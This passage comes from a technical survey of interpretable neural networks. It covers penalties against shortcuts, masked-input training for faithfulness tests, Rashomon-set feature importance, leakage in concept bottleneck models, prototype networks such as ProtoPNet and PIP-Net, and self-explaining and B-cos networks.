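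The choice of penalty also affected whether an auditor could still detect the background. A penalty on the slope alone left the background readable in the network's representation. Some other penalties multiply the slope by the amount of background present, so training can lower them by shrinking either factor. The network largely stopped representing the background under these penalties, and the original detector for it no longer worked. A designer who wants to keep checking for a shortcut may prefer the plain slope penalty, even though it was not the most accurate.

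A low penalty is weak evidence that the model has stopped relying on the background, because training reduces the penalty directly. Accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background is better evidence in this experiment. Sarpong and Commey likewise conclude that such penalties do not replace separate tests of faithfulness.

### Training with missing inputs

Many tests of faithfulness remove part of the input and check how the model's output changes, which is unreliable if the model was never trained on inputs with parts missing. A designer can prevent this in advance. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) worked with RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. That training hides only about 15% of the words, and the model tends to lose its ability to handle the "hidden" marker when developers later train it for a particular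 task, such as classifying letters from the bank's applicants.

Madsen and colleagues train the model with hidden tokens (words or parts of words) so that the marker replacing them stays familiar. In half of the examples at each training step, they hide a random share of the tokens, from 0 to 100 percent. They leave the other half intact so that the model also stays good at ordinary text. On 16 classification datasets this caused no loss of performance, though training took somewhat longer and the larger version of RoBERTa sometimes failed to train properly on two artificial datasets. When they hid every token, models with ordinary training did worse than always guessing the most common answer, but models trained the new way did not. In a statistical comparison of the models' internal values, partly hidden texts looked like normal input only after the new training.

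Importance scores then take little computation to test. The researchers hide the tokens that a method ranks highest, a tenth at a time, and recompute the ranking after each step. If the ranking is faithful, performance should fall faster than when they hide tokens at random. On film reviews, the average gap between the two was about 52 percentage points for a method that hides one token at a time and records the change, 32 for integrated gradients, and 12 for plain gradients. A variant that multiplies the gradient by the input scored −4, which is worse than random. A search for the most damaging order of tokens scored highest, at 56, but it optimises the quantity that the test measures.

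This comparison is fairer than one on an ordinary model, but it cannot show how much the training improved the scores, because the test isn't valid on a model without that training. It also favours methods that separate evidence for an answer from evidence against it, because hiding only the supporting words can push the model to the opposite answer. The trained model is still RoBERTa, so the bank could learn reliably that the word "redundancy" counted against an applicant, but not how the network combined it with the rest of the letter.

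### Importance across all good models

Every score so far belongs to one model, so Fisher and colleagues measure importance over the whole Rashomon set. They define a model's reliance on a feature as a ratio,

model reliance = average loss with the feature shuffled / average loss with the data intact,

so 1 means no reliance and 2 means that shuffling doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest value among all models in the Rashomon set.

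The bank's two correlated features show how wide the range can be. The cost of a loan is again 3D plus noise, where D stands for debts and R for repayments. Take all linear models whose error is within 0.2 of the best, which is 1. Three of them are:

| Prediction | Error | Error with debts shuffled | Reliance on debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.97R | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1 |
| 3D | 1.00 | 19.00 | 19 |
| 6.16D − 3.16R | 1.20 | 76.7 | 64 |

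Debts are essential to the second model but irrelevant to the first. The range for the whole set is about 1 to 64. Its upper end comes from a strange model with two large weights that nearly cancel, and limiting the size of the weights would exclude that model. The range therefore depends on both the tolerance and which models the designer allows.

If the upper end of the range is low, no good model relies much on the feature, so the bank can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the lower end is high, every good model needs the feature, so the bank should measure it carefully. Here the lower end is about 1, so the bank can do without debt figures as long as it keeps the repayment figures.

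Fisher and colleagues also used the method to study COMPAS from outside. They fitted flexible models to the COMPAS violence scores of Florida defendants and calculated how much the good models relied on two groups of features. The range was 1.00 to 1.56 for race and sex together, and 1.77 to 3.61 for age, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge. If at least one of their good models relies on each group as much as COMPAS does, race and sex play at most a modest part in the score. But the range for race and sex includes 1, which means no reliance, so it doesn't establish whether COMPAS uses them at all. When they wrote, such ranges were practical to compute for linear models and some flexible relatives, but computing them for neural networks was still an open problem.

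Small changes in the data can also change the range a great deal. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 random resamples from an artificial dataset of 124 cases. The number of good decision trees varied from ten to over ten thousand across the resamples. The range for one feature, measured as a difference so that 0 means no reliance, was −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and 0.33 to 0.36 in another. An analyst would call the feature optional based on the first resample but essential based on the second.

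Their remedy is to average over resamples. For each one, a program finds all the good models and calculates the share whose importance for feature *j* is at most *k*. The Rashomon Importance Distribution is the average of these shares:

RID_j(k) = average over resamples of (good models with importance ≤ k / all good models).

If 20%, 60% and 40% of the good models in three resamples give a feature an importance of zero or less, RID_j(0) is the average, 40%. The feature then has a 60% chance of mattering in a good model. Rudin and colleagues recommend RID because it works with almost any importance score. In simulations with known formulas, Donnelly and colleagues found that the intervals RID produced from one dataset contained the true importance in 95% of new tests. RID was the only method they compared that did this well and also separated every relevant feature from the irrelevant ones.

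They then looked for genes associated with high levels of HIV in infected cells from two donors. The top result was LINC00486, a gene that nobody had linked to HIV before, with a 78.4% chance of positive importance. Model class reliance alone would have missed it, because the gene's importance range included zero in 96.2% of the resamples. Biologists could now test the gene in an experiment, but the finding is not evidence that it affects the virus.

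The method works only when a computer can find the whole Rashomon set, which in 2023 meant sparse trees, linear models and closely related models. It also counts every good tree equally, so a feature can score highly because it appears in many nearly identical trees.

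## Can a neural network be made to reason through concepts people can name?

A photograph doesn't come with ready-made features, as a bank's records do. One solution is to have a network first estimate properties that people can name, such as "striped chest", and then predict from those estimates alone. This layer of estimates is called a concept bottleneck because everything the network uses from the image must pass through it.

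### From pixels to concepts to a species

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, *g*, is usually a large network that turns an input *x* into a score for each concept. The second, *f*, is usually small, often just a weighted sum, and turns those scores into the prediction f(g(x)). Each training example needs the right answer, *y*, and the right value of every concept, *c*.

Suppose a model distinguishes two similar birds, the Savannah sparrow and Le Conte's sparrow, using three concepts. Its second part computes this logit for "Savannah":

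z = −1 + 4 × (striped chest) + 1 × (white throat) − 3 × (warm-coloured eyebrow).

For one photograph the scores are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3, so z = −0.7. That gives a 33% chance of a Savannah sparrow, so the model answers "Le Conte's". A birdwatcher can see that the chest is striped without knowing the species, and she sets the first score to 1. This raises z to 2.9 and the chance to 95%, so the model's answer changes to "Savannah".

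Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave these models their name and compared three ways to train them. (The idea is older, but ordinary networks had overtaken the early versions in accuracy.) In independent training, *g* learns to predict the concepts while *f* learns from the true concept values, and the two parts are combined only afterwards. In sequential training, *g* comes first and *f* then learns from its scores, mistakes included. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising the average of

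task loss( f(g(x)), y ) + λ × Σⱼ concept loss( gⱼ(x), cⱼ ).

The first loss measures errors in the final answer, and the second measures errors in each concept *j*. The model is an ordinary network when λ is close to zero, and its training approaches sequential training when λ is very large.

The choice of training method affects how well corrections work. If *g* tends to give real stripes a score of only 0.6, sequential training lets *f* learn to treat 0.6 as stripes. Independent training trains *f* on only zeros and ones, which are also the values people enter when they correct a score.

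### Knee X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the models on two datasets. One had 36,369 knee X-rays, each labelled with a grade from 0 to 3 for the severity of arthritis and with radiologists' assessments of ten concepts, such as bone spurs. The other had 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 yes-or-no attributes for features such as wing colour.

| Training | X-rays: typical error in the grade | Birds: species wrong |
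|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by two to seven percentage points. On the X-rays, a sequential model trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it, so concept labels may be worth collecting when new patients are hard to find.

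The bottleneck also helped when backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted birds of each species onto their own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 63% of the birds wrong, compared with 48% for the joint model. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so the training photographs for that concept covered many backgrounds.

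To study corrections, Koh and colleagues simulated a perfect expert by replacing predicted scores with the labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy on birds also rose, though a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes. Independent models benefited most. The bird results are optimistic because the researchers had set the labels by majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, they labeled every crow as having black wings, so each corrected value also revealed something about the species.

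One result was a warning. When they set λ very low on the X-rays, correcting the concepts made the predictions slightly worse.

### When a score carries more than its name

That can happen because of leakage, which means that a concept score carries information beyond what its name says. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a model that must tell cats from dogs using only "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so the true values are useless. But suppose joint training leads to these scores:

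| Photograph | Fur | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concepts look perfectly accurate, and *f* can identify the animal by checking which score is higher. Suppose someone sees that the dog has fur and sets that score to 1. Fur now scores higher than tail, so the answer changes from "dog" to "cat", even though the information the person entered was correct.

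*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) reports leakage in the knee models, found by leaving only one concept in the bottleneck at a time. A predictor given the true value of that concept had a typical error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept, while the joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. Because the joint models' score for the concept led to better predictions than its true value did, the score almost certainly carried other information about the knee.

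Margeloiu and colleagues hoped that independent or sequential training would avoid the problem, since *g* then never sees the final answers. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential training does not. They used two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits from which they had removed every 4 and 5, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". They trained the concept part first, froze it, and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. If the scores had conveyed only "no", the second network would have been right half the time, but it reached 69%. A score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary of the concept, so even two scores that both amount to "no" carry information about the shape of the digit.

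A missing concept makes leakage worse. In another of their tests, the answer was "yes" when at least two of three independent facts were true, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of the facts. The true values of those two facts allow an AUC of at most 0.875. A joint model reached 0.999, so it must have passed information about the third fact through the scores named after the other two.

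Good final predictions therefore don't show that the concept scores are right. With λ at 0.01, a joint model tested by Havasi and colleagues named the right bird species in 82.1% of photographs but got all 112 attributes right in only 0.1%. With λ at 0.1, species accuracy was nearly the same, at 82.7%, but the model got all the attributes right in 47.9% of photographs.

### Faithful but misnamed

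In the cat-and-dog model, raising the fur score changes the output exactly as the weights in *f* predict. The model uses the score to compute its output, so it passes the causal test Gao and colleagues proposed, and an explanation that cites the score is faithful. But the name "fur" is wrong, because small differences in the score encode the species.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate requirements. Alignment means that if a person would say a change makes an object rounder, the model's score for "round" must also rise. Dependency means that the output must not change while the concepts stay fixed. One could test the sparrow model's alignment by editing stripes onto a plain chest to see whether the corresponding score rises, then changing other parts of the bird to see whether that score stays the same.

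Researchers often look for leakage in the concept scores. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes leakage as extra structure in the distribution of a concept's scores. For example, the scores of birds that all lack stripes might form separate clusters for different species. Another approach is to estimate how much more information a concept's predicted score carries about the final answer than its true value does. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports 0.052 on this measure for a standard bottleneck model and 0.002 for an energy-based version. But the energy-based model scored so low because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so low leakage alone doesn't show that a model uses its concepts.

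### Yes-or-no concepts

The simplest fix is to round every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches *f*. The cat and the dog above then get identical scores, as they should. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) confirmed this on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the answer. Accuracy was high with unrounded scores and fell to about 50% with rounded ones.

Rounding concept values to yes or no is less safe when there are many concepts, since twenty yes-or-no values can distinguish over a million cases. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more information about the digits than one might expect.

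Rounding also loses accuracy when a model predicts each concept separately. Suppose a blurred photograph shows an animal with either fur or scales, and the model gives each a 50% chance. If it draws the two values independently, a quarter of the draws have both and another quarter have neither. Havasi and colleagues therefore predict the concepts one after another and feed each value into the next prediction, so that "fur" rules out "scales". On the bird photographs, this raised the share with every attribute right from 68.0% to 81.4%, and species accuracy from 79.5% to 81.7%, about one point below the best leaky model. Corrections also worked better, because correcting one concept updates the related ones. The method needs more computation, and on hospital records each pass through the training data took about six times as long.

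Modelling the concepts together could in principle let leakage occur in a new way, but *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which uses a different joint model, found no sign of this in its tests. Leakage now looks largely solvable when the concept list is complete.

### When the list is incomplete

Most lists are not complete. A strict bottleneck assumes that the concepts contain everything in the input that bears on the answer, and Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), whose survey *What's in the Bottle?* covers more than 100 papers, treat this assumption as the root of the conflict between accuracy and readability. Havasi and colleagues measure how nearly it holds with a completeness score,

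C = (information the concepts give about the answer) / (information the concepts and the input together give about it),

which is 1 when nothing is missing.

A side channel adds unnamed units to supply information that the named concepts leave out. Koh and colleagues had warned that this would make corrections unreliable, since the unnamed units might also carry the concept being corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that designers should accept some leakage and control it. With only 22 bird concepts, a strict independent model classified the species correctly 47.6% of the time, while a model with 500 unnamed units reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts about as accurately.

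Espinosa Zarlenga adds a third loss to keep corrections useful. It measures errors in the final answer after a program has replaced every concept score with its true value. With this loss, correcting concepts raised accuracy even in models where corrections had previously had almost no effect. The side-channel model with this loss also weighted the concepts much as the strict model did. For each species, the two shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted units. Two strict models trained from different random starts shared 4.5, while the side-channel model without the extra loss shared only 2.0 with the strict model.

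Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that there is little reason to prefer the strict model, because experts also give partial explanations. That seems right for a birdwatching app, but when somebody may contest a decision, it matters that the strict model's listed concepts fully determine its answer. Most of the less strict model's extra 26 points presumably come from units that nobody can read.

Concept embedding models, introduced in 2022, put the extra information inside the concepts. For each concept, the network computes two lists of numbers from the image, one for when the concept is present and one for when it is absent, and mixes them according to the concept's probability. Correcting a concept selects one of the two lists, along with the extra information it contains. Training includes random corrections, so *f* learns to respond to them. The concepts lose their clear meaning, because a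 list of numbers called "striped chest" can encode much besides stripes. In *Measuring What Matters*, a concept embedding model leaked about twice as much as a standard bottleneck (0.098 against 0.052), though this comes from a single training run.

People rarely correct every concept, and correcting only a few can do harm. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained side-channel models on 80 sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. In models trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss, correcting all 50 helped slightly on average. But in 91% of the orders, the average loss was at some point higher than with no corrections, probably because *f* had learned to combine particular errors in the scores with the unnamed units, and a correction changes only the scores.

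Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty for any single correction that raises the loss. The share of harmful orders fell to 51%, and the average worst increase fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004, while species accuracy stayed at about 78%. The remaining harm is small on average but may be larger for some birds. They also found more harm when the concept set left out more relevant information, so a more complete set is still the most direct way to reduce it.

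### Concepts proposed by a language model

Better lists cost money, since labeling the 11,788 birds for 112 attributes takes 1.3 million labels. Label-free concept bottleneck models, introduced in 2023, avoid this work. A language model is given the class names and proposes concepts for them. An image-text model such as CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a phrase, then supplies the target score for each concept in each picture.

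In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) tested whether the proposed concepts matter by replacing them with terms from Roman law, and then with random strings such as "yeoxs". The models still classified photographs from 100 classes correctly more than 85% of the time.

In the popular design, each concept score is a weighted sum of the numbers in an image representation *h*, and each class score is a weighted sum of the concept scores. If A and B are the matrices of these weights, the class scores are B(Ah) = (BA)h, so each class score is also a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*. When there are enough concepts, *f* can undo the concept layer's mixing, so the concept names don't affect accuracy.

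Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear step inside the concept part, so the two matrices no longer merge. Accuracy with random words then fell by about 25 points. This is a real improvement, but accuracy remained far above the 1% expected from guessing, so nonsense words still carry a good deal of information about the picture.

The repair reduced accuracy. With relevant concepts, the model was 82.3% accurate, compared with 91.3% for a classifier applied directly to the same image representation. Training the model to imitate that classifier raised its accuracy to 85.5%, and with a stronger image network and a different image-text model the gap shrank to 0.4 points (96.1% against 96.6%). However, Tapli and colleagues caution that nobody has yet established whether models trained by imitation leak. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* found strong leakage in the original label-free design: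 scrambling the concept information should have reduced accuracy to chance, but did not.

They also propose a check on the concept list before training. For each picture, it takes the 100 best-matching concepts and measures how evenly the match is spread over them. The maximum, 4.61, means all 100 match equally well. On the 100-class photographs, concepts from the language model GPT-3 scored 3.66, Roman law 4.50 and random strings 4.57. The difference was much smaller on the birds, where the attributes that people had labelled scored 4.31 and Roman law scored 4.49.

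This check can expose an irrelevant list, but it can't show that the score for "striped chest" is high for pictures of striped chests. Knab and colleagues likewise separate choosing concepts from detecting them in data. With a language model, choosing concepts takes much less work. To check detection, somebody still has to compare the scores with a sample of pictures that people have labelled, and for specialised medical images there may be no image-text model good enough to supply the scores.

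### People making the corrections

Nearly all the results on corrections come from simulated experts who never make mistakes. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) instead tested 705 people in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*. Each person classified ten items, either photographs of the two sparrows above or emails that might be fraudulent. Some had no help, some saw the model's answer, some also saw its six concepts, and some could change those concepts and see the answer update. The model was right on eight of the ten items.

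People mostly changed the concept values that were wrong. In the bird experiment, they changed 33% of the wrong values and only 5% of the correct ones. The gap was smaller in the email experiment, at 22% and 9%, probably because concepts such as "time pressure" are partly a matter of opinion. In both experiments, about a third of the people who could change concepts never did.

People's accuracy on the birds was 73% without help, 79% with the model's answer alone, 82% with visible concepts and 83% with concepts they could change. The differences among the three groups with help were small enough to be due to chance. Excluding people who never changed a concept, the last group reached 86%, which was just significantly better than the group that saw the answer alone, but those who remained may have been more motivated. On the emails, people who could change concepts did no better than those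 who saw only the answer.

People left two-thirds of the wrong values for the bird photographs uncorrected, even though there were only six concepts and Bogani and colleagues had chosen photographs in which all six were clearly visible.

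## Can a neural network be built to show the evidence for each prediction?

A concept bottleneck needs someone to choose its concepts in advance. Some other networks don't need a list of concepts, because their output is a sum whose terms a person can inspect. In a prototype network, each term measures how closely part of a new image resembles part of a training image. In self-explaining networks and B-cos networks, each term is a feature multiplied by a weight that the network computes separately for each input.

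### Matching parts of images

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, which most later prototype networks build on. It learns from photographs labelled only with the right answer, and classifies a new bird photograph like this:

1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, with a list of 128 to 512 numbers for each square.
2. The model compares every square with its stored prototypes, which are lists of the same length. Each species has ten, so 200 species have 2,000.
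3. For each prototype, the model keeps only the similarity at the best-matching square.
4. It multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to get a score for each species.

The similarity between a prototype and a photograph is

s = max over squares of log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) ),

where *d* is the distance between the square's numbers and the prototype's, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7.

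In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head matched a prototype head of that species with a score of 6.5, and its wing matched a prototype wing with a score of 4.4. Each match has a weight of 1, so together they add 10.9 to the score for that species. For each match, the reader sees a box around part of the photograph next to the patch of a training image it matched.

Training begins by adjusting the image network and the prototypes together to minimise

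classification loss + λ₁ × (squared distance to the nearest prototype of the right species) − λ₂ × (squared distance to the nearest prototype of any other species),

with both distances averaged over the training images. The weights stay fixed during this stage, at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. The program then replaces each prototype with the numbers for the closest square in any training image of the same species. Without this step, a prototype would be a list of numbers with no picture to show. Chen and colleagues prove that the replacement doesn't change a correct prediction if the prototypes move only slightly and the leading species is far enough ahead. In the last stage only the weights change, and an L1 penalty pushes the negative ones towards zero, so that the evidence for a species comes mainly from its own prototypes.

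"This Looks Like That" compared six standard image networks with ProtoPNet versions of each. On cropped bird photographs, the ProtoPNet versions ranged from 2.9 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary network to 3.5 points less accurate. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best networks of the time, but tripled the number of prototypes to check.

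### Reading mammograms

Doctors also compare new scans with typical cases, so mammography seems a natural use for prototypes. In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) first trained a plain ProtoPNet on breast lesions. Its accuracy was high, but many of its matches lay in healthy tissue. The data came from only 484 patients at Duke University, so more training was unlikely to solve the problem.

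They made two main changes. A radiologist marked the informative part of the lesion's edge on 30 images, and training penalised prototypes that matched anything outside the marks. The model also averages the best 5% of matching squares, because an edge may be spiky in several places. The final model has only 11 prototypes, for edges that are sharply outlined, blurred or spiky. These were the results on 78 test images:

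| Measure | IAIA-BL | Plain ProtoPNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for the type of edge | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Share of highlighted area inside the lesion | 94% | 51% | 53% |
| Share on the part the radiologist marked | 41% | 24% | 24% |

For the ordinary network, the highlighted area comes from GradCAM++, the better of two post hoc tools they tried.

IAIA-BL predicts cancer from the three edge scores alone:

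malignancy score = 6 × spiky − 16 × sharply outlined − 10 × blurred.

A logistic formula then converts this score into a probability. The AUC for cancer was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for a network that could use the whole image and 0.91 for radiologists, who had more information about the patients. With only 75 cases, the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. Barnett and colleagues note that a more accurate probability would seldom change a doctor's decision, because any lesion with more than a 2% chance of cancer should get a biopsy. They argue that the model is useful for its description of the lesion's edge, which a radiologist can check and overrule. They had not yet tested whether radiologists who use the model make better decisions.

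### Similar to whom?

A prototype explanation works only if the patches the network treats as similar also look similar to the reader. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that they may not, because the network measures distance between lists of numbers, and two patches can have similar numbers without looking alike.

To test this, they took bird photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly and added noise too faint for people to see. They chose the noise to make a prototype of a head, for example, match the bird's stomach better than its head. This worked for at least one of the five best-matching prototypes in 99.5% of 200 photographs with one image network and 93.0% with another. In the examples they show, the model still named the right species, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the wrong match.

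Such noise is unlikely to occur by accident, but their other experiment used JPEG compression, which is common. They saved the training photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves marks that people barely notice. Accuracy was 80% to 82% when the test photographs were compressed in the same way, but fell to between 45% and 50% when they were uncompressed. Similarity scores also dropped sharply for patches that looked the same to a person. The networks had evidently learned to use the compression marks, but their explanations showed only heads and wings. This is a serious problem for hospitals, where scans from different machines can differ in ways that nobody sees.

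Hoffmann and colleagues also tried training on photographs with added noise. This cut the success rate of the first attack to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on clean photographs fell by about 20 points. Compressing random training photographs of every species worked better against the JPEG problem. Accuracy on uncompressed photographs was 76% to 78%, and the similarity scores became much steadier, though they still varied somewhat. This remedy requires knowing in advance what kind of damage to expect.

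The box around the matching part can mislead too. Each square of the grid draws on a much larger area of the photograph, so pixels outside the box may affect the match. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, changed only pixels outside the box, and in one example the similarity fell by 75%. The 94% figure for IAIA-BL has the same weakness, since it records where the similarity is high, not which pixels caused it.

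Sacha and colleagues reduce the problem by passing each training image through the network twice. On the second pass, they hide everything outside the matching region, and they penalise any difference between the two similarity maps. They also hide random rectangles during training. The method made the matches more robust in all four kinds of prototype network they tested, and the second pass increased training time by about 40%.

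### Prototypes that people recognise

ProtoPNet's prototypes can be odd partly because it learns them from class labels alone. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with drawings of children who are happy whenever there is a sun or a dog. Training encourages all the happy pictures to share a prototype, so ProtoPNet can represent the sun and the dog with nearly the same numbers. It then classifies the pictures correctly, even though the sun and the dog don't look alike to people.

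PIP-Net first learns its prototypes without labels. A program makes two altered versions of each image, for instance with different colours, and trains the network to assign matching patches to the same prototype. A penalty ensures that every prototype gets used, since otherwise the network could assign every patch to the same one. The network then learns to link prototypes to classes, using weights that are never negative and mostly zero. If an image contains none of the learned prototypes, every class gets a score near zero and the model can return no prediction.

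Nauta and colleagues measured the improvement by taking the ten patches that best matched each bird prototype and calculating how often they showed the same body part. The average was 46% for ProtoPNet and 65% for PIP-Net with the same type of image network. PIP-Net reached 93% with a newer image network, so much of its gain over ProtoPNet came from the network rather than the new training. That version classified 84.3% of birds correctly and needed an average of only four prototypes to explain its chosen species. On a more varied set of 158 classes, its accuracy was 85%, compared with 91% for the ordinary network.

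These scores show that a prototype usually refers to one body part, which is easier to achieve than full agreement about similarity. A person who sees two matching wings still can't tell whether the colour, the shape or the texture produced the match. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) therefore shows several training patches for each prototype. The reader still has to guess what the patches have in common, but might notice, for example, that they are all the same shade of blue.

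*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 papers on prototype networks and concluded that what a model scores as similar still differs from what a person sees as similar. Retraining can also produce different prototypes, and so different reasons for the same prediction. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that people often find unclear prototypes even in PIP-Net, and proposes splitting mixed prototypes with the user's help.

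Papers on newer designs report further progress. In a survey of 120 people, participants rated the bird parts from *DisParQ* (2026) as more consistent than PIP-Net's. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) reports prototypes about 17% closer to the new image than those of the best earlier method, but it measures closeness with formulas that only approximate human judgement.

Prototypes can still expose some faults. Elhadri and colleagues show a PIP-Net, trained on skin images, that uses the coloured patches beside harmless spots as one of its prototypes for those spots. A doctor would see at once that the patches have nothing to do with skin, whereas nobody could have seen the compression marks in the bird photographs.

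### Weights that change with the input

Self-explaining neural networks, which David Alvarez Melis and Tommi Jaakkola proposed in 2018, keep the form of a linear model but let the weights depend on the input:

f(x) = a₀ + a₁(x)x₁ + a₂(x)x₂ + … + aₙ(x)xₙ.

The features x₁ to xₙ can be columns in a table or properties that an earlier part of the network extracts from an image. For each case, the explanation lists the features with their weights.

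This form guarantees very little on its own, because any model can be written in it. For example, the bank's model predicts 3D from debts *D* and ignores repayments *R*. A network could make the same predictions by giving debts a weight of 0 and repayments a weight of 3D/R, but the explanation would attribute the whole prediction to repayments. The explanation would also be unstable. Two borrowers with debts of 2 both get a prediction of 6, but the weight on repayments is 3 for the one with repayments of 2 and 6 for the one with repayments of 1.

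Ji and colleagues describe the remedy as a constraint that each weight must approximately equal the slope of the output for that feature. The actual slope is

∂f/∂xᵢ = aᵢ(x) + Σⱼ xⱼ × ∂aⱼ/∂xᵢ.

The second term comes from the weights changing as the feature changes, so the penalty favours weights that stay nearly constant around each case. In the bank's model, the true slopes are 3 for debts and 0 for repayments. At D = R = 2, the misleading weights of 0 and 3 each differ from these slopes by 3, so the penalty is 3² + 3² = 18 if the program sums the squared differences. Weights of 3 and 0 match the slopes and have no penalty.

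Requiring an exact match everywhere would be too strict for many tasks, because the output, apart from the constant a₀, would have to double whenever every feature doubled. An approximate match has the same limits as other slopes and slope penalties, because the weights may fail for larger changes and for cases between the training examples.

### One linear map for each input

B-cos networks, which Moritz Böhle and colleagues introduced in 2022, get their weights from the structure of the network instead of a penalty. An ordinary neuron computes the product of the length of its weight list, the length of its input and the cosine of the angle between them. Gao and colleagues give the B-cos version as

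B-cos(x; w) = ‖ŵ‖ × ‖x‖ × |c|ᴮ × sign(c),

where *c* is that cosine and ŵ is the weight list rescaled to length 1. With B = 1, this is an ordinary linear neuron. A larger B shrinks the output unless the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. Suppose the input is (3, 4) and the weights are (1, 0). The input has length 5 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 3 with B = 1 but 5 × 0.6² = 1.8 with B = 2. To produce a large output, training has to align the weights with patterns that occur in the input.

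The formula can also be written as |c|ᴮ⁻¹ × (ŵ · x), an ordinary weighted sum whose weights have been scaled by |c|ᴮ⁻¹. In the example, the scaled weights are (0.6, 0), and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Once the input is known, every layer is therefore a fixed table of weights, and a network with L layers computes

f(x) = W_L × … × W₂ × W₁ × x = W(x) × x.

Multiplying the tables together gives a single table W(x), which assigns one weight to each pixel for each class. The pixels' contributions add up exactly to the class score if the network adds no constants along the way. Many ordinary networks also reduce to a linear map for each input, because their neurons either pass a sum on unchanged or replace it with zero. But these networks add constants, so part of the score can't be attributed to any pixel, and their design does not encourage the weights to resemble the evidence.

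Gao and colleagues list reduced expressive power and less efficient training as the main drawbacks of this family of designs, which also includes additive models and KANs. They also describe B-cos language models, a 2025 extension of the approach to text. Developers take a trained language model, replace its standard transformations with B-cos ones and train it further, which costs less than training from scratch. The aim is to show more faithfully how much each word contributed to a prediction.

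### What is exact about the sum

A list of contributions can add up exactly to the output without being faithful, because it doesn't always predict what happens when somebody changes the input. In the B-cos example, the second number contributes 0 to the output of 1.8. Yet changing it from 4 to 0 raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. The second number affected the weight on the first, and the list of contributions leaves that out.

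Prototype networks have the same limit in a different part of the computation. A reader can check how ProtoPNet adds up its similarities, but the similarities come from an image network with as many as 161 layers, which is no easier to read than any other. In a self-explaining network, the computation of the weights, and often of the features, is hard to follow. All three designs pass the causal test that Gao and colleagues propose, because their terms produce the output, but none lets a person follow how the network computed those terms.

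People can still test a term by experiment. Elhadri and colleagues suggest changing one property of an image, such as the colour of a wing, and checking whether the prototype still matches. If turning a red wing blue barely changes the score, colour was not the reason for the match, however similar the two patches look.

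## Can separately meaningful representations be learned without labels?

Concept bottlenecks need labels for every concept, and most prototype networks need the right answer for every training image. Some researchers have tried to train networks to find the meaningful parts of an image without either. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, tested this on 737,280 small computer-drawn pictures of a heart, an oval or a square, each at one of 1,024 positions, 6 sizes and 40 angles. Ideally, a network given only the pixels would use one number for size, another for horizontal position and so on, so that enlarging the shape would change only the size number. Researchers call such a representation disentangled, and they call properties such as size and position its factors.

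### Squeezing a picture through a few numbers

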